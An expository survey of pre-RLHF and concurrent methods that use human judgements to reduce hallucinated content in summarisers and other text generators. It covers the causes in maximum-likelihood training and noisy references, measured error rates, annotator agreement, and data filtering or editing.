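# Training text generators with human judgements to reduce fabricated content, before and alongside RLHF

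## What fabricated content is and how ordinary training produces it

Text generators are programs, nearly all of them neural language models, that write summaries, answer questions or carry on a conversation. Their output can read well and still contain fabricated content, meaning statements that neither the source text nor the facts support. Researchers mostly call these statements hallucinations, and sometimes confabulations. From about 2017 to 2022, research groups tried to reduce them with human judgements. People marked which outputs a source supported, or which answers were good, and developers used the marks to clean training data, change the training objective, build automatic judges or choose examples for imitation. Some of this work came before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and some ran alongside it. In RLHF, developers fit a model to human judgements and then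 train the generator to produce outputs that this model scores highly.

One news story is enough to show the distinctions that matter. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about the London mayoral race. Cut down to three sentences, it runs roughly like this:

> Zac Goldsmith has won the vote to be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. His main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. The current mayor, Boris Johnson, will step down next year.

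Compare three possible summaries:

1. Zac Goldsmith will stand for mayor of London.
2. Sadiq Khan has won the vote to be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London.
3. Zac Goldsmith will stand for mayor of London in 2016.

An output is faithful if the source supports every statement in it, and factual if its statements are true of the world, whatever the source contains. The first summary is both faithful and factual. The second contradicts the story and is false, and it is the only one that counts as fabricated content in the strict sense. The third is factual, since the election did take place in 2016, but it is not faithful, because the story gives no year. A summary can also be faithful but false, for example if the story names the wrong winner and the summary repeats the mistake.

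Researchers disagree about whether the third kind of summary is an error. Maynez and colleagues argue that added background knowledge is acceptable as long as it is true. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019), Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues told their raters to count extra information against a sentence even if it was true and valuable. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) classifies true additions separately from false ones. Most published "hallucination rates" count everything the source does not support, so they are closer to an upper bound on fabrication than to a measurement of it.

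### What the training loss rewards

Summarisers of this period learned mainly from pairs of a source text x and a reference summary y, usually written by a person. Software splits y into tokens (words or pieces of words), y_1 to y_T, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise the following quantity.

```
L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ( y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), x )     summed over t = 1 … T
```

Here p_θ is the probability the model gives to the next reference token, given the source and the preceding reference tokens. Minimizing the loss maximizes the probability of the reference text, hence the name maximum-likelihood training. The loss depends only on the probability of the reference token at each position, so it doesn't matter how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong tokens.

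Suppose the reference is the first summary above and, with made-up probabilities, the model gives 0.6 to "Zac" and 0.3 to "Nigel" at the first word, and 0.6 to "stand" and 0.3 to "run" at the fourth. Each position adds −log 0.6, about 0.51, to the loss. The gradient on a wrong token's score equals that token's probability, so training pushes "Nigel" and "run" down equally hard. Yet "run" would have been a good word, while "Nigel Goldsmith" is a nonexistent politician whom one of the systems tested by Maynez and colleagues named as the leader of UKIP. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) gives this as one reason for replacing the maximum likelihood objective, which does not distinguish a made-up fact from a choice between synonyms.

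One could object that the problem ought to go away with enough training, and in principle it would. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, write out the relation:

```
KL( p_ref || p_θ ) = E[ −log p_θ ] + E[ log p_ref ]
```

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the human writers. The first term on the right is the training loss, and the second does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss brings the model's distribution closer to the writers'. Writers sometimes use "run" in place of "stand", but they do not use "Nigel" in place of "Zac", so a model that matched them perfectly would still produce the synonym but not the invented name. Real models do not match the writers perfectly, and nothing in the loss makes their remaining errors more likely to be synonyms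 than invented names.

### Reference texts with details that the source lacks

Matching the writers is a good aim only if they kept to the source, and often they did not. If the reference for the Goldsmith story is the third summary, the loss favours a model that gives "2016" a high probability, although nothing in the input indicates that year. From many such pairs, the model can learn that summaries of election stories tend to contain a year. It will then supply years for other elections, whether or not those years are correct.

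Kang and Hashimoto checked how common such pairs are in Gigaword, a dataset that uses the first sentence of a news article as the source and the headline as the reference. They sorted 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the sentence. In one pair, the source reports that Microsoft is finally unveiling a new operating system, and the headline adds that businesses can have it on Thursday. Headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the source. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained new facts. The loss is also unbounded, so a model that gives zero probability to a single reference, however bad, incurs an infinite loss. The model therefore has to reserve some probability for unsupported details, and the references that are hardest to justify from the source add the most to its loss.

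Other datasets were worse. WikiBio pairs the fact table from a person's Wikipedia page with a short description of the person, and Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% of the descriptions contain information that is not in the table. For example, Michael Dahlquist's table gives the dates and places of his birth and death, and lists his instrument as drums. His description adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. This is true, but no system could work it out from the table.

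Routine data cleaning does not catch this problem. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, searched two large news datasets for crude flaws in the reference summaries, such as links to other articles, placeholder text and leftover HTML. These flaws affected less than 6% of each portion of the data. A reference that mentions Silkworm has none of them. It is well written and correct, and a reader notices the problem only by comparing it with its source.

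### How often the trained systems went wrong

In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) said they were the first to examine faithfulness in abstractive summarisation, which rephrases the source instead of copying sentences from it. They read 100 outputs of a standard neural model trained on Gigaword with the loss above, and judged 68 faithful, 27 fake and 5 too incomplete to tell. One source sentence reported that the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims had been postponed, but the summary stated that the Bosnian Muslims had been postponed. That summary scored well on ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, which counts the words and phrases an output shares with the reference.

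The 30% figure that later papers repeat comes mostly from Kryściński and colleagues at Salesforce Research. They took 200 article–summary pairs from randomly chosen abstractive models, ignored clumsy language and looked only for factual inconsistency with the article. They found it in 60 pairs. In one article, a teacher tackled a student who had opened fire at a school; in the summary, the teacher opened fire. Within the year, *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), from the same group, cited rates of "up to 30%" across several studies. The samples were small, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 24% to 36% for the Salesforce result and 18% to 36% for the earlier count of 27 in 100. A few of the models in circulation were also not purely supervised, because their training added an automatically computed reward, such as a ROUGE score.

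When Kryściński and colleagues asked people to rate the output of 13 systems on 100 articles, the correlation between ROUGE and the ratings for consistency with the source never exceeded 0.08 across all systems together. Researchers who ranked models by ROUGE could therefore raise their scores for years without noticing how often the summaries were wrong.

Maynez and colleagues ran the largest of these summarisation studies. They drew 500 test articles from XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and collected five summaries of each, four from different systems and one by the BBC journalist. In these 2,500 summaries, three trained annotators marked every span that the article did not support. They separated intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material in the article, from extrinsic errors, which add material from outside it. In a second round, annotators with access to Wikipedia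 and Google judged whether the unfaithful system summaries were nevertheless true. The first three columns below give the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word.

| Source of the summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful, or unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
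| Transformer trained from scratch | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| Transformer that starts from pretrained BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that the journalists were, by this count, about as unfaithful as the machines. This is because an XSum "summary" is the introductory sentence that stood above the article, so it may contain a name or a date that the article itself does not. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. The models learned to add details at much the same rate, but without the journalists' knowledge, and only 3% to 11% of their unfaithful summaries turned out to be true. (The paper puts the erroneous share for the BERT-based model at over 90%, but its own counts give 89%.) The data cannot account for all the errors, though. The systems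 misrepresented the article itself more than twice as often as the journalists did, and the network that could copy words from the source had the highest rate of that error. A model can copy a name correctly and still attribute the wrong action to that person.

The 30% reported in 2019 and the 75% reported in 2020 come from different counting rules and datasets, so the increase doesn't show that systems got worse. The Salesforce group counted factual inconsistencies, whereas Maynez and colleagues counted any summary with even one unsupported word, and training on their dataset's reference summaries strongly encourages additions. Even within the second study, the figure depended on the counting rule. Annotators marked something in 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries, about 93%, but requiring all three annotators to agree lowered the figure.

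In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether the data or the models were to blame. They audited three dialogue datasets in which people had chatted with a snippet of source text in front of them. Two linguists read 200 human replies from each dataset and found material the snippet didn't support in 62.0%, 66.5% and 63.9% of them. More than half of this material was opinion and personal experience, which is normal in a chat and hardly fabrication. The researchers then trained three models on each dataset. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produced unsupported material in 79% to 82% of its replies, 15 to 19 percentage points more than in the human replies it was trained on. The other two models mostly stayed nearer the human rate. One of them, built to keep to the snippet, fell well below that rate on one dataset, at 36%.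 However, another 42% of its replies there were supported by the snippet but did not fit the conversation, and most of these were passages copied from the snippet.

Poor references explain much of the fabricated content, and training on them can make the problem worse, though it is less certain why. Among other explanations, Dziri and colleagues suggest two that they did not test: a model that always saw correct preceding words in training goes wrong when it has to continue from its own mistakes, and random sampling picks improbable words.

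### Two meanings of "before RLHF"

Work with human judgements can come before RLHF in two senses, which people often confuse. A method may have appeared before RLHF became the usual way to train assistants, or it may be an earlier step in the same training run. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned their model with the maximum-likelihood loss on Reddit posts and the summaries that the posters had written, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then fit a reward model to human comparisons and started reinforcement learning. Both later steps started from the SFT model's parameters, and the reward included a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Reinforcement learning therefore also has to undo any tendency to add details that the model learns in SFT.

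So supervised methods that are old in the first sense can still be current in the second. The periods of supervised and reinforcement learning also overlap. Several of the works below come from *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation.

- 2017: Cao and colleagues fed their summariser extracted facts as a second input, and the number of fake summaries fell from 27 to 6 in 100. People judged the results but did not supply the training signal. Li and colleagues, meanwhile, trained a dialogue model on those of its answers that people had labelled correct.
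- 2018: Kreutzer and colleagues trained a translation system on translations that people had rated well.
- 2019: Kryściński and colleagues published their 30%. Hancock and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot on what its human partners typed. Böhm and colleagues had already moved on to a learned reward, fitted to ratings of 2,500 news summaries, and Ziegler and colleagues did the same with rankings.
- 2020: Kang and Hashimoto dropped high-loss examples from training. Maynez and colleagues used their labels to train a selector that picked one of four systems' summaries, and the faithful share rose from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.7%. (A selector without those labels, trained only to predict whether one text follows from another, had reached 31.5%.) Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to summaries in the same year.
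- 2021: *Hallucinated but Factual!* combined the two lines, with a reward for factuality in the training of a summariser.
- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues used human rankings to train models to follow instructions. Glaese and colleagues still ran supervised training on dialogues that people preferred and that complied with a set of rules, and Dziri and colleagues were still finding unsupported replies in the standard dialogue datasets.

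## What people are asked to judge and how well they agree

Different projects in this timeline asked people for a yes or no, a rating, a ranking or a better reply. *Bridging the Gap* covers all of these with one definition, in which a judgement is a function h that takes an input x and one or more outputs y_1 to y_n and returns some feedback f.

```
f = h( x, y_1, …, y_n )
```

For a yes-or-no question about one summary, x is the article, n is 1 and f has two possible values. Researchers choose n and the possible values of f, and that choice limits how much a model can learn from each label. The definition is a simplification because two people often give different feedback on the same output.

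### One faulty summary in five formats

Take the Goldsmith story again, and suppose a model summarises it like this:

> Zac Goldsmith will run against Boris Johnson for mayor of London in 2016.

The story names Sadiq Khan, not Johnson, as the likely rival, and gives no year. A careful rater might label the summary as follows.

| Format | Label | What a trainer learns about the error |
|---|---|---|
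| Supported or unsupported | Unsupported | Something in these 13 words is wrong |
| Accuracy from 1 to 7 | 4 | Something substantial is wrong |
| Choice between outputs | Worse than "Zac Goldsmith will stand for mayor of London" | Something makes this summary worse, perhaps not an error at all |
| Marked spans | "Boris Johnson" contradicts the story; "in 2016" is not in it | Which words are wrong, and in what way |
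| Correction | "Zac Goldsmith will probably run against Sadiq Khan for mayor of London" | Which words are wrong, and what the story supports instead |

A yes-or-no label is quick to give, but it applies to the whole sentence. If a developer lowers the probability of everything labelled unsupported, the probability of "Goldsmith" falls along with that of "Johnson".

The 4 in the second row follows the accuracy scale that Stiennon and colleagues used to evaluate summaries of Reddit posts. A 1 is for a summary that is "completely wrong, made up, or exactly contradicts" the post, and a 7 is for one with "no incorrect statements or misleading implications". A substantial unsupported statement brings the score down to 4, and even a small one limits it to 5. The scale therefore measures faithfulness to the post, so a summary whose only flaw is the unsupported year 2016 could get no more than a 5,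 even though the year is right. The score also doesn't depend on the number of errors, so a summary with one substantial invention and a summary with three can both get a 4.

These scores were for evaluation only. For training, the OpenAI team collected choices between two summaries. The instructions for labellers list six qualities and give more weight to those near the top. Accuracy comes third, after how well the summary represents the post and how clear it is. In one of the comparisons, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress because she might cry in front of her future mother-in-law. In one summary, she was having doubts about trying on dresses, which she never explicitly wrote. The other summary was accurate but left out most of the post. Four of seven labellers chose the inaccurate one. The researchers picked this case from ten disputed ones to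 illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how often labellers prefer an inaccurate summary. But a reward model fitted to the majority's choice would learn to score the summary with the invented doubt higher. Labellers also only choose the better of two summaries, so when both contain inventions, the preferred one does too.

Marked spans avoid this mixing of qualities. Maynez and colleagues collected them for summaries. Professional translators also mark faulty spans under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, recording the type and severity of each error. In 2023, *Bridging the Gap* still listed that scheme among the kinds of feedback that developers had not fully used to improve generators.

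A correction provides most of the information that the other formats collect. Comparing it with the original word by word shows the faulty spans, the two versions together form a comparison, and a model can imitate the corrected text. But corrections take longer to write, and there is rarely a single right one ("Zac Goldsmith will run for mayor of London" would also do). When Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with minimal edits, other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, or 76.4% when the edits made the summary shorter. The figure for shorter summaries matters for fabricated content because the easiest way to repair an unsupported detail is to delete it, though the edits in this test covered improvements of every kind.

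### Ratings or comparisons

Many researchers assumed that people compare two outputs more reliably than they rate one. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on translation. An earlier attempt to train a system on about 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shop had produced disappointing results, and unreliable ratings were the suspected cause.

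They took 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences, similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 students chose the better of each pair or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice, to check whether people agreed with themselves. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

```
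α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)
```

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Between raters it was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons, so agreement was low in both formats. Some students were stricter than others, and correcting for this raised alpha for ratings to 0.28. People were more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. Dropping inconsistent raters helped more than changing the format, and alpha reached 0.51 for the eight most consistent students in the rating task. The ratings were also easier to learn from. A model trained to predict them tracked translation quality better than one trained on the comparisons, although both tracked it weakly.

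The students found it hardest to weigh different types of error against each other and to rate long sentences with very few but essential mistakes. None of this concerned fabrication directly, but rating a fluent summary with one wrong name is a similar problem.

Ratings worked less well for OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Labellers at first scored outputs from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently, and many scores fell around 7 or 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks by guessing in that range. Scores also drifted as the model changed during training and labellers got used to its new output. The team switched to asking labellers to pick the best of four outputs. This is compatible with the finding of Kreutzer and colleagues, who could correct for each person's strictness afterwards because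 they had a fixed set of translations and many ratings from each person. When the model keeps changing, a correction based on earlier ratings may no longer fit.

### How far OpenAI's labellers agreed with its researchers

Ziegler and colleagues instructed labellers that a summary is bad if it includes information that is not in the text. To check the labels, two of the researchers answered 100 questions that five hired labellers had also answered. On Reddit summaries, the two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

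The paper's main text says the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, but a table in the appendix gives 38% and lists 46% as the labellers' agreement with each other. The main text's figure for a second task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, also matches the table's figure for agreement between labellers. Most likely, the main text uses the wrong row for both tasks, and 38% is the correct figure for the first.

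Stiennon and colleagues tried to close this gap. They paid new labellers to train on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these the labellers immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers dropped labellers who were too slow or disagreed too often. Labellers wrote down how they interpreted each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed after reading it. The researchers also held office hours, discussed hard cases in a shared chat room and kept comparing their own answers with the labellers'.

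Agreement percentages for four options and for two are not directly comparable, so the last column below rescales them as (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). Guessing then gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

| Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with each other | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: labellers with each other | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
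| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with labellers | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: labellers with each other | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with labellers | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |

The comparison is rough because the summaries came from different models and the later project left out ties. But the researchers agreed with each other about as often in both projects, while the labellers agreed with the researchers much more often in the later one. Some of that increase came from selection, since the team kept the labellers who agreed with it. The 77% agreement shows that people can learn to apply the researchers' idea of a good summary, but it doesn't measure whether that idea puts enough weight on accuracy.

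The researchers' agreement with one another rose to about 95% when they discussed a comparison, so much of the remaining disagreement was not a matter of taste. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison to get more comparisons. Discarding labels that labellers were unsure about, or labels from weaker labellers, did not improve the reward model.

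Both projects' papers report agreement rates, so *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) is too harsh in claiming that nobody had evaluated how reliable their preferences were. But the rates measure agreement on which summary is better overall, and two labellers can agree on that without either noticing an invented detail. Ziegler and colleagues also saw that when all four summaries have defects, a labeller has to decide which defect matters least, and honest people will decide differently. They suggested asking labellers to describe a problem or correct it. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still accept that the other has found a real one.

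### One sentence at a time

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, asked crowd workers the narrower question of whether the source supports a particular sentence, and gave them a list of seven error types. They call a supported sentence "factual", where this report uses "faithful". The examples below apply the error types to the Goldsmith story.

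| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The event or relation itself | Goldsmith has lost the vote to be the Conservative candidate. |
| Entity | Who or what takes part | Khan has won the vote to be the Conservative candidate. |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | Johnson will step down next week. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | Khan is likely to stand. He has won the Conservative vote. |
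| Discourse link | How two statements connect | Johnson will step down because Goldsmith has won the vote. |
| Out of article | The article lacks the information | Goldsmith will stand in 2016. |
| Grammar | The sentence has no clear meaning | Goldsmith the vote candidate has been rival. |

Workers judged 2,250 summaries that various systems had written of news articles in XSum and a CNN and Daily Mail dataset. Three workers read each sentence in the context of its summary, decided whether the article supported it, and if not, chose one or more error types. The labels apply to whole sentences, so a worker would label the summary with Johnson and 2016 as containing an entity error and an out-of-article error without identifying the words responsible. Workers first had to score above 85% on a test, and the researchers continued to check their attention by inserting artificial errors.

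The three workers' judgements of whether a sentence was supported had a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, 91% of workers sided with the majority. Since at least two of the three always do, the lowest possible figure is 67%, and 91% means that one worker dissented on about 27% of the sentences. Agreement on the type of error was lower, with a kappa of 0.39, even though this figure covers only sentences that all three had judged unsupported.

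The workers' majority verdict came much closer to an expert's, with a kappa of 0.86 on 201 items. In earlier work by Falke and colleagues, agreement with experts was only 0.65 for three crowd workers and 0.74 for more than nine. Pagnoni and colleagues credit their list of error types, which makes people look for specific faults before giving a verdict. That is plausible, but their workers were also better trained and judged single sentences. Agreement was lower in a pilot where people rated whole summaries. The comparison also used only one expert.

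The error types are useful even when the labels are noisy, because they show that the common errors differ between datasets. On XSum, where reference summaries often add details, most errors were out-of-article or entity errors. On CNN/Daily Mail, the most common were entity and coreference errors, and removing unsupported details from the training data would do little to prevent pronoun mistakes. *FRSUM* (2022), a later study of summarisers, merged three of the seven types (coreference, discourse-link and grammar errors) into one class because they seldom occurred.

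### Confident wording

Agreement between raters doesn't help if they all overlook the same errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, suspected that people find fewer errors in text that sounds confident. They had five language models of that year summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They told the models to make some answers cautious and uncertain and others authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers, who did not see these instructions, checked the answers for seven kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. The table gives the percentage of answers with an error, excluding refusals.

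| Tone of the answer | Factual error, crowd | Factual error, researchers | Misstates the request, crowd | Misstates the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowd workers and the researchers ranked the types of answer in opposite orders by number of factual errors. The researchers found the fewest in the cautious answers, probably because these were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd found the most there. In assertive answers, the crowd reported about one factual error for every eleven that the researchers found. The last two columns are closer to the summarisation studies, because the request included the article whenever the task was to summarise one. The effect persisted even when workers had the text in front of them.

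The researchers' own rates are uncertain because they knew what they were testing and had only about 60 answers for each tone, as the 300 answers also covered simple and complex wording. It is therefore unclear whether assertive answers really contained more errors, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 2.2% against 24.6%.

Haste probably contributed. Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes a pair. First impressions also influenced their judgements. In a separate test, workers marked more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different prompt, although the mismatch doesn't affect whether the statements are true. Another group, who gave only an overall score from 1 to 5, penalised factual errors far less than refusals and gave higher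 scores to answers that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). Reward models are usually trained on people's choices between outputs, which rest on the same kind of overall judgement.

By contrast, the workers in Pagnoni and colleagues' study nearly matched an expert, which suggests that training and narrow questions make a large difference. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained and well-motivated annotators, or several annotators per answer. However, extra annotators only average out mistakes that differ from person to person. If most annotators shared a tendency to trust confident wording, the majority vote would still reflect it.

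## Removing, masking and penalising unsupported text in training

Once people have marked part of a reference text as unsupported, a developer can remove or rewrite the reference, keep it but leave the marked words out of the loss, or add a loss term that makes those words less probable. The rest of supervised training is unchanged, with no reward model. People cannot read millions of references, so two of the four main studies below trained a classifier on a few hundred or a few thousand labels and used it to mark the rest. In those two, the classifier's mistakes carry over to the summariser along with the labellers'.

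### One unsupported word under three losses

Suppose the reference for the Goldsmith story ends with "in the 2016 election", and a labeller has marked "2016" as unsupported because the story gives no year. For illustration, say the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "the", 0.1 to "2016" and 0.4 to "election". The loss on these three words depends on how the developer handles "2016".

```
ordinary            −log 0.5 − log 0.1 − log 0.4         = 0.693 + 2.303 + 0.916 = 3.91
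"2016" masked       −log 0.5           − log 0.4         = 0.693         + 0.916 = 1.61
"2016" penalised    −log 0.5 − log (1 − 0.1) − log 0.4   = 0.693 + 0.105 + 0.916 = 1.71
```

The important difference between the losses is how each one changes the score from which the model calculates the probability of "2016". Their totals can't be used to rank them, because they add up different terms.

The ordinary loss raises the score of "2016" in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The pushes on "the" and "election" are weaker, at 0.5 and 0.6, so the unsupported word has the largest effect on the model. With the mask, the push on "2016" is zero. Its probability can still change because all words share the model's parameters, but this position no longer contributes. The penalty lowers the score, but only in proportion to 0.1. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*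 (2026) derives this downward push and shows that it equals the word's current probability. A word that the model would hardly ever write is therefore barely penalised, while one with a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the push that "2016" gets here.

If a developer removes a whole sentence because the year it gives for an election is unsupported, the model also loses what it could have learned from the words "the" and "election". Rewriting the ending as "in the election" keeps both words and gives the model an example of leaving out the year. This requires a person or software that can identify what to cut.

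### Dropping headlines that the source does not support

Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, began with an error by what was then the best model on Gigaword. Given a sentence about home sales and a tax credit that expires "this fall", the model wrote that sales had risen in November, although the article had appeared in August. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to make such additions from the training headlines.

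To check, they had three people judge whether a text entails its headline, meaning that the headline must be true if the text is. The judges saw 1,000 pairs of text and headline from Gigaword and 1,000 from JAMUL, a collection of Japanese newspaper articles. The text was the first sentence of the article for Gigaword and the first three for JAMUL, because models in the two languages usually get that much as input. At least two judges said yes for 70.3% of the English pairs and 61.4% of the Japanese ones. With the full article as the text, the figures rose to 92.8% and 94.2%. So most of the unsupported headlines were supported by parts of the article that the model doesn't usually see.

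That suggests the simpler remedy of giving the model the whole article. Matsumaru and colleagues considered this but filtered the pairs instead, partly because training on longer inputs takes more computation and might make the headlines worse. The Japanese training set also contained only the first three sentences of each article.

For English, they took RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that had already learned to recognise entailment from another dataset, and trained it further on 761 of their labelled pairs. It correctly classified 91.7% of the 179 pairs held back for testing. No large entailment dataset existed in Japanese, so they needed more labels. Five crowd workers judged each of 12,000 new pairs, and the researchers kept the roughly 6,700 on which at least four workers agreed, using 5,033 for training. The Japanese classifier reached 83.9% accuracy on the rest. Its accuracy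 across all pairs is probably lower, since the test left out those that people found hard to agree on.

The classifiers then removed 29% of 3.8 million English training pairs and 51% of 1.7 million Japanese ones. Human judges had found only about 39% of the JAMUL headlines unsupported, so the Japanese filter probably removed many good pairs too, although the training pairs came from a different collection. To make up for the lost data, the team had a model write new headlines for the discarded articles and added them to the training set as if they were references.

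| Measure | English, all pairs | English, filtered and refilled | Japanese, all pairs | Japanese, filtered and refilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, according to a person | 77.1% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 92.7% |
| Truthful, according to the classifier | 85.8% | 93.6% | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| Overlap of headline words with the source | 75.4 | 79.9 | 89.1 | 90.7 |
| ROUGE-1 against the reference headline | 35.80 | 35.85 | 48.08 | 45.62 |

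The first row is the most important and the least certain. One person read 109 headlines from each model in each language, so the gains amount to nine headlines in English and three in Japanese. If the two English models produced truthful headlines equally often, a gap of nine or more would still occur about 12% of the time. The classifier scored 10,000 English headlines, but it had also selected the training data, and a model trained on that data can learn to make the kinds of error the classifier misses. The person read no headlines from a model trained on the filtered pairs alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing bad pairs and how much from the machine-written replacements.

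Readability did not suffer much. The judge found one incomprehensible English headline from each model. But the new headlines took more of their words from the source, and the Japanese ones matched the references less closely. One English example suggests what the models had learned. The source sentence reports that suspected Muslim militants killed five men who had formed a patrol group in their village. The model trained on all pairs placed the killings in Kashmir, although they happened in southern Egypt. The other model's headline was "Suspected Muslim Militants Kill Five", which names no place.

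Filtering is wasteful because it discards a whole headline over one unsupported word, even when the rest is correct. Matsumaru and colleagues suggested that future work remove only the unsupported words.

### Rewriting the references by hand

Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) at Google had people do this for sentences about tables. For *ToTTo*, the team collected Wikipedia tables and sentences that seemed to describe them. Annotators edited these sentences in fixed steps instead of writing new ones, because descriptions written from scratch tend to sound alike.

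One table lists the competitions of the German sprinter Gabriele Becker. The original sentence mentions that she had won a national under-23 title and was then selected for the 1995 World Championships. An annotator first highlighted the table cells that support part of the sentence. In the next step, the annotator could only delete words, and removed the national title because the table doesn't contain it. The annotator then replaced "she" with Becker's name, so that the sentence could stand alone, and repaired the grammar. A second group of annotators corrected any remaining grammatical errors. The result was "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay."

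The deletion step changed 85.3% of the sentences and cut their average length by about 40%, from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. Later repairs raised the average to 17.4. Annotators disagreed most often about whether the table supported a verb. For example, Becker's table shows that she took part in a race, but it is debatable whether it also supports "was selected to run". The final training set had 120,761 examples, all edited by people and used without an intervening classifier.

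The team then trained several models on the revised sentences, and raters judged 500 outputs from each of the best two. Both models were built from BERT, one from a version trained only on books and the other from a version trained on books and Wikipedia. The raters also judged the human revisions as if they were another system's output.

| Source of the sentences | Faithful | Fully fluent | Highlighted cells covered | Less informative than the reference |
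|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human revisions | 93.6% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 18.3% |
| Model pretrained on books | 76.2% | 88.1% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Model pretrained on books and Wikipedia | 73.6% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 53.9% |

About a quarter of the models' sentences contained something unsupported, even though almost all the references were faithful and raters applied a lenient rule, accepting a statement if either the table or one of the references supported it. Unfaithful references therefore cannot be the whole explanation. In one case, the table shows that Western Province lost to Transvaal in the 1939 Currie Cup, a rugby competition, but the model wrote that Western Province had won. Every name in its sentence came from the table. Deleting unsupported phrases from training sentences does not teach a model to identify the winner correctly.

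Both models were less faithful on tables whose headers had not occurred in training. The share of faithful sentences fell from 81.1% to 66.6% for the model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, but only from 78.7% to 74.2% for the other model.

The raters did not see any output from a model trained on the original Wikipedia sentences, so there is no baseline to show how much of the 76.2% is due to the revised references. The drawbacks are clearer: people had to edit more than 100,000 sentences, the models' sentences often left things out, and roughly one in eight was not fully fluent.

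*Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) examines the input tables of the same dataset. An annotator marked the errors in 1,508 outputs of two models, and then in 169 of the problematic ones after the input tables were corrected. Some apparent fabrication by the model can start with a badly laid out table.

Software can do a narrow version of this editing. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) describes a corrector for summarisation data that treats a name or other entity in the reference as fabricated if it matches nothing in the source. The corrector's most aggressive setting deletes the unmatched entity. This rule would probably catch "2016" in the Goldsmith references without any human labels, but it would pass a reference stating that Khan had won the Conservative vote, because Khan is in the story.

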